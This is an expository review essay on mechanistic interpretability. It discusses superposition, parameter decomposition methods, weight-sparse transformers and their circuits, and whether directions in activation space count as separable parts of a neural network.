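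Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and changed the loss from the square of the error to its fourth power in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Suppose a network can either ignore one of two features, with errors of 0 and 1, or handle both imperfectly, with an error of 0.8 on each. Ignoring one feature gives a lower total when the errors are squared (1 versus 1.28), but handling both gives a lower total when they are raised to the fourth power (about 0.82 versus 1).

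With the new loss, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well. Each input activated its own group of 5 to 7 neurons, called a codeword, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. The researchers took the activity one input produced and placed it on another input's codeword. For every pair of codewords of equal length, the network's strongest output switched to the second input. They also rebuilt the network from the codewords and three numbers, and its loss was only 1.13 times the original's. The obvious strategy's loss was about 28 times as high.

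Stefan Heimersheim is a co-author of all three papers. The two later results are compatible, because the original model probably didn't compute in superposition but a modified one probably does. The modified network is the clearest example so far of separate operations sharing the same neurons. All its neurons are polysemantic, yet each of the 100 functions has an identifiable implementation. The separation isn't perfect, because the codewords overlap and the network reduces all its outputs somewhat to limit the interference.

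It is unclear how much this tells us about language models, which are trained to predict tokens, not to minimize either of these losses. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites one relevant result, also by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who perturbed large language models and found evidence that the models correct errors in specific features. Hänni and colleagues' deeper constructions need such corrections to stop errors from building up between layers.

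### Splitting weights instead of activations

Braun and colleagues had built the compressed-computation model to test parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights into pieces. In the earlier network with two memories, for example, the weights (2, 1) can be split into one pattern for each memory, and each pattern matters for only one of the two inputs. They can also be split into (2, 0) and (0, 1), but then both pieces matter for both inputs. Parameter decomposition favors the first split because it uses only one piece for each input.

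The most developed version is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use on a small language model. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the activation extends along v and writes that amount along u. A helper network estimates the piece's importance g for each token, from 0 to 1. The researchers then multiply the piece by a number between g and 1, which leaves a piece with g = 1 unchanged but can weaken or remove one with g = 0. The model's output should hardly change. Training minimizes a weighted sum of five terms.

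| Term | What it penalizes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Output changes under the most damaging removals that a search can find | Faithfulness to the model's mechanisms |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Output changes under random removals | The same |
| Importance minimality | The sum of gᵖ over all pieces, with p above 0 | Few important pieces per token |
| Frequency minimality | Importance again, with a higher rate for pieces that often matter | Pieces that don't combine unrelated jobs |
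| Weight difference | The gap between the original weights and the sum of the pieces | Pieces that add up to the network |

A test needs to remove pieces in many combinations because some may cancel each other out. If two pieces push the output in opposite directions by equal amounts, removing either one alone changes the output, but removing both does not. A test that only removed them together would wrongly classify both as unused.

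According to Bushnaq and colleagues, parameter decomposition can recover the known mechanisms of toy models even when these are spread over several neurons, attention heads or layers, or use features in superposition. In a toy transformer, it also found induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieve what followed it. But these tests require the mechanism to be correctly understood, and the compressed-computation model turned out to work differently from how its designers thought. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their own network as a replacement test.

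Bushnaq and colleagues divided all 24 attention and MLP weight matrices of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. This produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205, or 2.1%, mattered for any one token. When they kept only the pieces that mattered for each token, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, roughly the difference between choosing among 15 and 19 equally likely tokens. The original model had reached that higher loss after about 12% of its training. Many pieces had a recognizable role. Those in attention layers typically spanned several heads, so individual heads, like neurons, may be poor candidates for parts.

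The decomposition did less well on its strictest test, a search for supposedly unimportant pieces whose combined removal would damage the output. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage as the KL divergence from the original network's predictions, which is 0 when the two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after a 20-step search and 25 after a 160-step search. They argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, but a divergence of 25 means that removing some combinations of these pieces can still severely distort the output.

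They also assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. If that were false, the method should need a large share of the pieces for each token or reconstruct the output badly. The figure of 2.1%, with a moderate rise in loss, is therefore some evidence that this model's computation is nearly decomposable. As with SAEs, a randomized model would be a useful control.

### Larger models and sparser pieces

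Other groups had trouble applying VPD to larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested it on one matrix of Gemma 2 2B. They showed a language model four texts that activated one piece of the matrix and a fifth that activated a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. With VPD's pieces, the model was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing. Yan and colleagues couldn't make the original version of VPD accurate enough on a GPT-2 matrix to include it in their circuit comparison. Although both groups were promoting a rival method and might not have found the best settings for VPD, their results agree.

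Cao and colleagues think part of the problem is that a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways. Their method links each piece to a sparse feature of the activations, and trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix instead of the whole model's. On the Gemma matrix, it scored 62% on the same test. It also gave interpretable pieces for one matrix of Qwen3-8B, and in GPT-2 small it found pieces that match a known circuit for deciding which person in a sentence receives something. They left out VPD's removal tests, which had mixed or negative effects on their results. Their pieces are easier to interpret, but there is weaker evidence that the model uses them separately.

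Sparse weight decomposition, the method of Yan and colleagues, makes the connections sparse instead of the use of pieces. It approximates a matrix W as the product of two matrices, A and B, that consist partly of zeros, and minimizes

‖hW − hAB‖²

over sample activations h, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. Each resulting unit reads from some of the inputs and writes to some of the outputs. Yan and colleagues applied this to one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, and to all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once. Units chosen for a task reached the same sufficiency and necessity as transcoder latents with fewer connections.

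Counting connections favours this method to some extent. In the GPT-2 matrix that Yan and colleagues studied most closely, a unit without zeros has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so it counts as 3,840 connections however simple its function is. Their replacement for the whole model lost accuracy until they retrained the nonzero entries. Retraining lowered the loss from 3.90 to 3.44, about the same as a model trained with sparse weights from the start. But it optimised for good predictions, not similarity to GPT-2, so the final units may partly describe a new model. Yan and colleagues also found that units feeding into a nonlinearity interact through it, and they warn against treating every unit as independent.

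### How far operations have been separated

Researchers have convincingly separated operations in a few toy networks and along selected paths in large models, such as the path from "Dallas" to "Austin", but not yet in a whole language model of practical size. The method with the most demanding test covers every layer of a very small model, but fails the harder versions of that test. The methods that have been applied to models with billions of parameters either cover a single matrix or take the attention patterns as given.

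This might only reflect the cost of the experiments. It would help to measure how the number of important pieces per token changes as models grow. If it stayed a small share of the total, and the decomposition held up under longer searches for damaging removals, the computation would be nearly decomposable, whatever its neurons looked like. If accurate reconstruction needed a growing share of the pieces, and training the decomposition better didn't help, that would be evidence that the network's operations are integrated, even if its features remained easy to read.

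## Training networks to be sparse from the start

Researchers can also train a network under a constraint that favours separable parts, rather than change the method for analyzing an ordinary network, and then compare the two networks' performance. If the constrained network has separable parts and performs just as well, the task doesn't require an integrated network.

### An activation function that favours single neurons

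Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinearity in a transformer's MLP layers. Many transformers used one called GeLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that neuron alone. They replaced it with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger numbers, so raising one neuron's input shrinks the other neurons' shares. In a layer of four neurons, SoLU turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) but turns (2, 2, 2, 2) into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Both inputs have length 4, but the first keeps about 95% of its length and the second only 25%. This difference favors giving each feature its own neuron during training.

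With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The team then added LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, and models of up to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

Some of the authors spent a minute or two on each neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They looked for a single rule that covered at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found one for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary neurons. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 42% and 33%. With 60 neurons from each version, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

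LayerNorm also gave the team a reason to distrust the improvement. Its output stays the same if all its inputs shrink by the same factor, so it can restore features that SoLU has suppressed. Elhage and colleagues suspected that features spread over many neurons were surviving in small activations that LayerNorm then enlarged. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, the neuron's weak responses were much more often to unrelated text. The check was informal and not blinded, but the team worried that anyone who looked only at the SoLU activations could miss such features. They later became more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest responses.

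SoLU therefore made more neurons readable, but it didn't show that the network could do without overlapping features. Performance fell when SoLU discouraged overlap and recovered when LayerNorm made overlap possible again, which Elhage and colleagues call circumstantial evidence for superposition. But they had originally added LayerNorm to make training easier, and easier training could explain some of the recovery.

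### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, constrained the connections instead. They trained transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later step made it large enough. The share of nonzero weights fell gradually during the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited the activations, but less strictly, allowing about a quarter to be nonzero.

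The team wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two continuations of some code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, the correct choice between ".add" and "+=" depends on whether a variable was defined earlier as a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit, or connected group of units, that could perform it. The search gave an on-off switch to every node, meaning a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. Switching a node off fixed its value at its average over the training text. The search reduced both the errors on the task and the number of nodes left on, with a target loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The researchers also checked each circuit by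 switching off only its nodes, and the rest of the network then did badly on the task.

Gao and colleagues found that circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges, the nonzero weights that connect nodes, as those in a dense model with a similar loss on Python code. Counting edges favours sparse networks. If ten nodes in a circuit could each feed ten others, a dense network has 100 edges between them, while a network with one in ten of those weights nonzero has ten. Some of the difference could therefore arise even if both circuits had the same number of nodes, though having fewer edges does make a circuit easier to follow.

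### From an opening quote to a closing quote

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in four steps:

1. The first MLP layer processes the opening quotation mark. One neuron responds to both single and double marks, so it detects that a string has opened. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. At the end of the string, a later attention head looks for earlier tokens with a strong "key" signal. The first neuron supplies this signal, so the head attends to the opening mark.
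3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from the opening mark to the current position.
4. A positive signal makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative one makes a single closing mark more likely.

We can describe each component's job separately, but none of the components is isolated. The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Only some nodes had exactly one meaning across all the training text.

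A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and another tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model treats the list as nested. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1, and the model should wrongly treat it as flat.

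The complete sparse model made this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. The explanation had predicted a failure in the whole network on inputs outside the original task, which is better evidence for it than a small circuit is. The dense models may also be averaging over brackets, but they could fail on long lists for other reasons.

The team interpreted only three circuits this way. They chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The third, which tracks a variable's type, was only partly interpretable.

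### The cost of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Much of this extra computation has little to do with whether the task divides into parts. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in its units for multiplying dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units, and scattered nonzero weights make poor use of the faster ones. Training also left many neurons dead, and Gao and colleagues doubt that training searches efficiently for the best pattern of connections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists unstable training and poor scalability as the method's main limitation.

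Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights predicted code more accurately and had smaller circuits. Making a model sparser without changing its total number of weights produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. The team had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Coupling a sparse model to a dense one

In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train new models a downside of the approach. Yan and colleagues avoid this by factoring the weights of an existing model. Gao and colleagues instead tried to make a sparse model explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at every layer.

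Part of the training rewards accurate translation. Another part runs hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalizes them for differing from the dense model's predictions. Each hybrid switches only once, because a model with 20 layers would otherwise allow 2²⁰ (over a million) combinations.

The researchers then gave both models code with a double-quoted string. In the sparse model, they set the signal for quotation mark type to its value for a single mark. They used the bridge to translate this change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A second edit, meant to make the dense model treat "return True" like "while True", also worked, but less well.

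These edits show that the dense model responds to a direction that matches a node in the sparse circuit, but not that it computes the type of quotation mark in the same steps. Training had also fitted the sparse model to the dense one, so some agreement was expected. A stronger test would change each step of the sparse circuit in turn and check whether the later steps changed correspondingly in the dense model. Varying the sparsity and the random seed would also help, as *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) does with five levels of sparsity and three seeds.

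### Doubts about the pruned circuits

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main comparison on models trained on simple stories. He measured circuit size by counting nodes, so the number of edges per node couldn't account for his results. In two tasks that required a pronoun of the right gender, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. In a third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

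Drori then searched for a circuit that the model had no reason to contain, one that continues a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary pronoun task took about 10 nodes for a similar score. Pruning can therefore create behaviour that the full network doesn't have, by choosing which nodes to switch off.

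Pruned circuits also behaved differently from the full model on new inputs. One task used sentences that named a man and a woman, and the right pronoun matched the first name. A circuit could succeed by using the first name, or by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. On new sentences where both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have relied mainly on the second name. Many pruned circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero.

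Drori set switched-off nodes to zero instead of to their average values, because this usually produced smaller circuits. He acknowledges that averages might have produced more faithful circuits, so some of these failures may not apply to Gao and colleagues' circuits. But Gao and colleagues concede that their own circuits don't pass a stricter test, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant value with values from other inputs. Drori attributes the failures to the pruning and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

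Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by testing one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. On new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it didn't. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010, restoring it where the rule applies recovers 0.008, and restoring it everywhere else recovers 0.001. The score is then the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, or 0.8. To pass, a weight must score at least 0.75 with a rule that applies to no more than half of the text.

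In their strictest test, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model passed, compared with 9.6% in Drori's sparse model and 1.5% in Drori's dense model of the same design. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights easier to explain, but most nonzero weights still have no short explanation. The low figure for the dense model doesn't show that it lacks separable parts, since a single weight may be as poor a candidate for a part as a single neuron.

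### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Limiting the number of active neurons has smaller drawbacks than removing connections. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a language model that does this in its MLP layers, and reports highly monosemantic neurons. Its experiments suggest that a moderate increase in width can offset the performance lost to extreme sparsity. We would expect this if an ordinary layer mixes features because it has too few neurons for them.

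Mixture-of-experts models divide a layer into many small networks and send each token to only a few of them. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), neurons in these models are less polysemantic than those in dense models. But the designers supply the separate networks, as in the experiment with letters that Bechtel cited.

Other researchers have made attention sparse in already-trained models. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), further training reduced GPT-2's active attention connections between tokens to 0.22% of those possible, while its loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. For the model OLMo, the figure was 0.44%, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. These models can therefore work with very few attention connections. But the extra training may have reorganized their computation, so the original models didn't necessarily work this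 way.

Dense models may also have sparser circuits than is often assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing computation as SAE latents. If they are right, some compact circuits exist without special training, although their neurons can still be polysemantic.

### What a sparse solution implies about a dense network

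The sparse models show that some tasks have a separable solution and that training can find it. A dense network may solve the same task differently. Two programs can both play perfect noughts and crosses, one by looking up every position in a table and the other by calculating ahead, so examining the second reveals little about how the first works.

The result also applies to fewer tasks than readers might infer from the matching losses. A network could use a separate circuit to close quotation marks but make harder predictions without separable parts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

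If a sparse network performs worse, the task may benefit from integration. But the network may also have too few neurons, training may have missed a good sparse solution, or the sparsity constraint may be too tight for the network's depth. For example, deciding whether a string of 1,024 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones requires every digit. A network can combine the digits in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, and finish after ten rounds. Although the task has separable steps, a network with three layers and only four inputs per neuron can't do it, because its output depends on at most 4³ = 64 digits.

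Researchers could test some of these explanations by making the sparse network wider or deeper. They could test the training procedure by checking whether it finds the solution to a task with a known sparse solution. The table lists the possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The sparse network matches the dense one, and experiments find the same steps in both | The dense network has separable parts that its neurons obscure | Whether this holds for other tasks |
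| The sparse network matches the dense one, but the dense one works differently | The task doesn't require integration | Whether the dense network is integrated or has other parts |
| The sparse network does worse until it gets more neurons, more layers or better training | The gap came from limited capacity or poor training | How the dense network performs the task |
| The sparse network does worse at every size and with every training method tried | The task may benefit from integration | Whether an untried method would close the gap |
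| The sparse network matches the dense one, but its circuits are unfaithful | Having few connections doesn't guarantee separable parts | Whether a better search would find the parts |

There is good evidence that closing quotation marks doesn't require integration, and the bridge experiment is an early sign that the dense model uses similar information. Wider sparse models are better at predicting code in general, which suggests that limited capacity explains at least part of the gap.

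A persistent gap would be more informative if it affected only certain kinds of prediction, since poor optimization would probably affect predictions more broadly. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models did poorly on largely the same tokens, with per-token losses about as strongly correlated as those of two dense models trained from different random seeds. This is slight evidence that there aren't many predictions that only an integrated network can make well, at least in small models of Python code.

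## Whether a direction in activation space counts as a part

Even if the swap from Texas to California worked on every prompt, someone could object that the network contains only neurons and weights, not a Texas direction, which is just a way of adding up neuron activations. If directions do count as parts, a network with polysemantic neurons may have been decomposable all along, and individual neurons were the wrong units to examine. But it may still be right to call the network integrated if directions are only a convenient description.

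### Vehicles and contents

The word "feature" makes this question needlessly hard. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use it both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as being a curve. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle of a representation and the property its content. Only vehicles can be parts of a network, so a direction might be a part even if nobody can say what it represents, and a latent might not be one despite having an obvious label.

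Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that some activity represents a property:

- Information: a probe can predict the property from the activity.
- Use: removing the information makes the model worse at its task.
- Misrepresentation: inserting the information where it doesn't belong makes the model more likely to treat the input as having the property.

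A direction for French would pass the test if a probe could read it, removing it made the model worse at predicting French, and adding it to the model's activations on English text made the model continue as though the text were French. Google DeepMind's experiment with a probe for harmful requests showed only that the first condition was met. But a whole layer could meet all three conditions for French, so meeting them doesn't show that something is a separate part. It must also be possible to change it without disturbing the other parts.

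### Distributed units, interventions and reuse

Bechtel and Richardson allow a functional unit to be spread out, provided that something in the system really performs its function. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, distinguishes structural decomposition, which divides a system by physical properties such as size and shape, from functional decomposition, which divides it by what its components do. He regards the directions found by sparse autoencoders as better candidate components than neurons. He also notes that scientists often infer a component's existence without observing it directly and still treat it as an essential part of the mechanism. However, he expects a complete explanation to combine the two kinds of decomposition.

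Rabiza points out that computers usually simulate networks with matrix operations instead of physical nodes, so a neuron that responds to cats and cars is no more a physical component of the chip than a direction that represents cats. If neurons have a better claim to be parts, the reason must lie in the computation, such as a ReLU acting on each neuron separately. That reason doesn't apply in the residual stream, where no such function acts on the coordinates.

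Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, also think that researchers will often have to look beyond neurons and layers, to circuits and to subspaces of a layer's activity. Their main example is the curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1, which spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters and was not specified by any programmer. The researchers who found it used artificial images to test whether its neurons recognized particular curved objects, and found that the neurons responded to curves whatever their colour or fill. A hand-built replacement for the circuit behaved similarly, which would probably not have happened if the account of its components were wrong. This is good evidence for parts that extend over many neurons, but weaker evidence about directions, since most of the neurons in the circuit had recognizable functions of their own.

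The best evidence that directions count as parts comes from interventions like the swap of states, where changing a few latents changed one step of the model's reasoning and left another largely alone. Reuse is further evidence. A pump is easier to recognize as a component if it also works in another machine, and so is a direction if it does the same job in many prompts. Rabiza cites the finding that some latents reappear in other models, but this shows only that the same pattern recurs, not that it has the same effects each time. The Texas latents have some claim to reuse with the same effects, because the California latents that replaced them came from a different prompt.

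### Why sharing neurons is not enough to make a network integrated

The most obvious objection to counting a direction as a part is that directions overlap in the same neurons, so nobody can physically remove one on its own. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, considers two ways of understanding the claim that a network's representations are distributed. Each unit might have its own content, with the layer representing an item through the combination of active units. A biological classification works like this when it identifies a family by the broader groups it belongs to. Alternatively, every weight might help represent every content, in which case only the network's entire function represents anything.

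Duede finds no independent reason to believe that units have contents of their own. He argues that there is even less reason to believe this if representation is fully distributed, because adding one training example or changing the learning rate could alter what every unit contributes. He compares full distribution to a Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, so that changing the signal at one moment changes the strength of every wave.

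But the comparison also shows why something distributed can still be separable. Each wave spans the whole signal, yet any one of them can change without the others, as with the two features turned by 45 degrees. Sound engineers rely on this when they filter a hum out of a recording.

Duede's argument therefore counts against single units. He wrote it in March 2023, before the main results on sparse autoencoders for language models. His conclusion is about whether a trained network is a detailed model of the outside world. This is a separate question from integration, because a network could have separable components and still model the world poorly. In one of his examples, researchers claimed that a network trained to predict an energy property of materials had learned domain knowledge, grouping chemical elements in its first layer and representing their interactions in later ones. He thinks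 such claims lack justification, but accepts that a network's internal states can have functions in producing its outputs.

Sharing neurons becomes a problem when a layer has more features than dimensions. Rabiza notes that whatever carries out a computation must have enough degrees of freedom (ways to vary), and such a layer has too few for every feature to vary independently.

### Parts that depend on the analyst

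A layer has infinitely many directions, and an analyst's dictionary contains only some of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that no dictionary is free of theory. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are sparse and lie along directions. Anyone who chooses the TopK design also assumes that a feature's activity is not usually both small and important. If that is false for some feature, TopK will tend to discard it, and an analyst can infer little about the network from its absence from the dictionary.

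Williams and colleagues think researchers worry too much about this because they assume that every network has one true decomposition. In biology, a neuron's firing can be a single step in one explanation and a mechanism of opening and closing ion channels in another, and neither description is the real one. They suggest judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. On this view, when a larger dictionary splits a latent into narrower ones, the two dictionaries may describe the network at different levels, so the split isn't necessarily a failure.

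This answers the problem of splitting well, but it is less complete for two dictionaries of the same size that contain different latents, because they aren't related as organs are to cells. They may both be legitimate, just as a map of counties and a map of river basins can both divide a country correctly. Each map is justified by what it helps predict, such as who collects the taxes or where the rain goes, and dictionaries should be judged in a similar way. If interventions on one dictionary's latents have the predicted effects and interventions on the other's don't, the second dictionary is worse.

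### Functions that depend on later layers

A direction's function depends on the neurons that read it. Suppose a layer outputs h₁ and h₂, and the only neuron that reads them computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂). Activity along (1, −1) then has no effect on the output, even if a probe can easily detect it, because the two contributions cancel. If the next neuron computed ReLU(h₁ − h₂) instead, activity along (1, −1) would matter and activity along (1, 1) would not. The first layer would be the same in both networks, so studying its activations alone could not determine which directions have functions.

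That is a strong objection to treating a dictionary as a parts list, but not to treating some directions as parts. A key has no function without a lock, but it is still a separate component from the hinge. For a network to be integrated in Bechtel and Richardson's stronger sense, a direction's effect would have to depend so heavily on the rest of the network that nobody could state its contribution separately. Attribution graphs can't fully test this because they hold attention patterns fixed, and attention is one of the main ways context could change what a direction does.

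### The strong feature hypothesis

Even if some directions are parts, the whole computation may not consist of them. The weak feature hypothesis is that networks represent many of their intermediate results as directions. The strong feature hypothesis is that they represent all of them this way, so a complete account of the directions and their interactions would be a complete account of the network. Considerable evidence supports the weak hypothesis. More examples of such directions add little support for the strong one, because a method that searches only for directions can't detect results represented in other ways.

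Researchers often add a third assumption, that each direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. This could be false even if the strong hypothesis were true. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a variable to count the repetitions, but that variable needn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network represented such a counter along a direction, someone who looked only at the texts that activated it might dismiss it as meaningless, because its function would be clear only from the procedure it belongs to.

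The strong hypothesis might also be false because a network's behavior can conform to rules that have no representation of their own. The experiments with chess-playing networks showed that a transformer trained on chess games represents the positions of the pieces. It also has to respect the rule for moving knights. It could represent that rule explicitly and look it up, but then it would need some way of applying the rule. If that required another explicit rule, the same problem would arise. At some point the network must conform to a rule without representing it explicitly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation.

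A direction for Arabic text records the network's conclusion that the text is Arabic, but it doesn't show whether the network reached that conclusion by recognizing letters alone or by using grammar as well. AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, is a clearer example of this gap. If it plays one move rather than another because the search led to better positions, its choice is easy to read at the end, but the reason need not be written anywhere, because it lies in the search as a whole.

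None of this would make a network integrated. AlphaZero has obvious parts, including a network that evaluates positions and a procedure that selects which positions to examine, even though neither contains the reason for a particular move. A language model's tacit knowledge could likewise come from separable pieces of its weights, or from weights that no one can divide into parts. If the strong hypothesis is false, the most direct consequence is that listing a model's features would not be enough to understand it, which undermines the proposal to make AI safe by checking every feature on such a list.

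Rabiza also thinks that large networks may resemble non-decomposable systems, in which interactions with many other components heavily influence what each component does. Mechanistic explanation might then work only for small subsystems. For the rest of the network, he suggests explanations based on the overall pattern of connections, which don't require assigning a function to each component.

### One layer and two verdicts

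Whether the layer with three features in two dimensions has separable parts depends on what counts as a part. If a part must be a piece of material that someone can remove, the layer looks integrated, because removing either neuron damages at least two features. The first neuron carries the horizontal coordinate and the second carries the vertical one. Fixing the first at zero erases feature 1, which lies along the horizontal axis, and weakens the readouts of features 2 and 3 from 1 to 3/4. Fixing the second at zero leaves feature 1 intact but makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable.

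One could define a part as anything whose value can change without changing the values the next layer computes for the other parts. By this definition, the features are separable when only one is active, because the ReLU then removes the interference, but not when two are active together.

If the features are sparse enough that interference between them causes errors on only 0.7% of inputs, someone who can accept errors on 1% of inputs should call the layer decomposable, and someone who can accept only 0.1% should not. Within such limits, the layer can be separated into directions in activation space that have distinct functions, even though its individual neurons do not.

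### Relative to which parts, and how exactly?

One could conclude that a system is decomposable or integrated only relative to a set of candidate parts, a tolerance for error and a range of inputs. "The network is integrated" would then be incomplete, like "the shop is on the left" from someone who hasn't said which way they are facing.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that the interpreter must also choose how to measure precision. A perfectly precise explanation would include a lot of noise, and someone who wants only rough control over a model needs less detail than someone who wants to guarantee its safety. Kästner and Crook similarly define the elements worth finding as robust patterns in the system that matter to an investigator's goals.

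A realist can accept all of this and still insist that the parts exist whichever questions people choose to ask, because the answers depend on the network. For example, being interested in the two neurons in the three-feature layer doesn't make them separable.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a stronger realism. By their definition, a mechanistic explanation must refer to real entities. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" describes a causal process but doesn't qualify, because the aether doesn't exist. To argue that features are real, they adapt the "no miracles" argument, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. They argue that a network that predicts new data well has probably captured some of the structure of the world. Likewise, an explanation that correctly predicts the network's activity at every layer, and holds up under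 intervention, has probably captured some of the structure of the network. They conclude that each network has a unique underlying explanation and that features are real variables in the computation, but they do not assume that features must be directions.

Duede's examples weaken the first step. Image classifiers can succeed by using shortcuts, such as the blurry backgrounds common in wildlife photographs, so good predictions don't show that a network has learned the structure people expect. Still, a network that detects blurry backgrounds has captured a real property of the photographs.

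The claim that only one set of directions is correct is harder to defend. If an explanation predicts a layer's activations, it predicts them equally well when rewritten in rotated axes. A realist can reply that the two versions behave differently under intervention, since changing one coordinate might affect one feature in the first version and several in the second. This is a reason to prefer particular directions when each has its own effect on later layers. It doesn't apply to the days of the week if the network arranges them in a circle and uses the whole circle as a unit, because any two perpendicular axes in the circle's plane describe it equally well. The plane could then be a real part of the network even though no single direction in it was.

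## Whether one recovered decomposition weakens every integration verdict

If some directions or planes are real parts of a network, researchers who examined only its neurons couldn't have found those parts. People have also judged brains, cells and other systems to be integrated after failing to separate them into parts, and perhaps they too were examining the wrong units.

The argument has five steps:

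1. Researchers examined single neurons in trained networks and couldn't find a separate function for many of them.
2. Others later used new tools, such as sparse dictionaries, to find directions in the same activations that do have separate functions.
3. So the earlier failure came from choosing neurons as the candidate parts, not from a lack of parts.
4. Investigators judged other systems to be integrated after similar failures.
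5. So those failures probably came from the investigators' tools too, and they give little support to the judgment that the systems are integrated.

There is good evidence that some directions, such as those for Texas, have separate functions, but nobody has separated all of a language model's operations. New tools therefore explain only part of the earlier failure to find separable parts.

Learning that a method was bad at finding parts doesn't show that the parts exist. Similarly, someone who learns that a thermometer is stuck at 5 degrees loses a reason to think it is cold outside, but doesn't gain a reason to think it is warm.

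The fourth step is the most doubtful because people reach verdicts of integration in different ways. Some connectionists, for example, based theirs on how networks store information rather than on a failed search for separable parts.

### Parts that change jobs

In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston criticizes "holist inferences", in which philosophers conclude that a system can't be decomposed because its parts are sensitive to context, interact continually and depend on the structure of the whole network. He argues that these inferences refute only atomism, the view that each part has a function we can specify with little reference to the rest of the system and that we should explain the whole by combining these functions.

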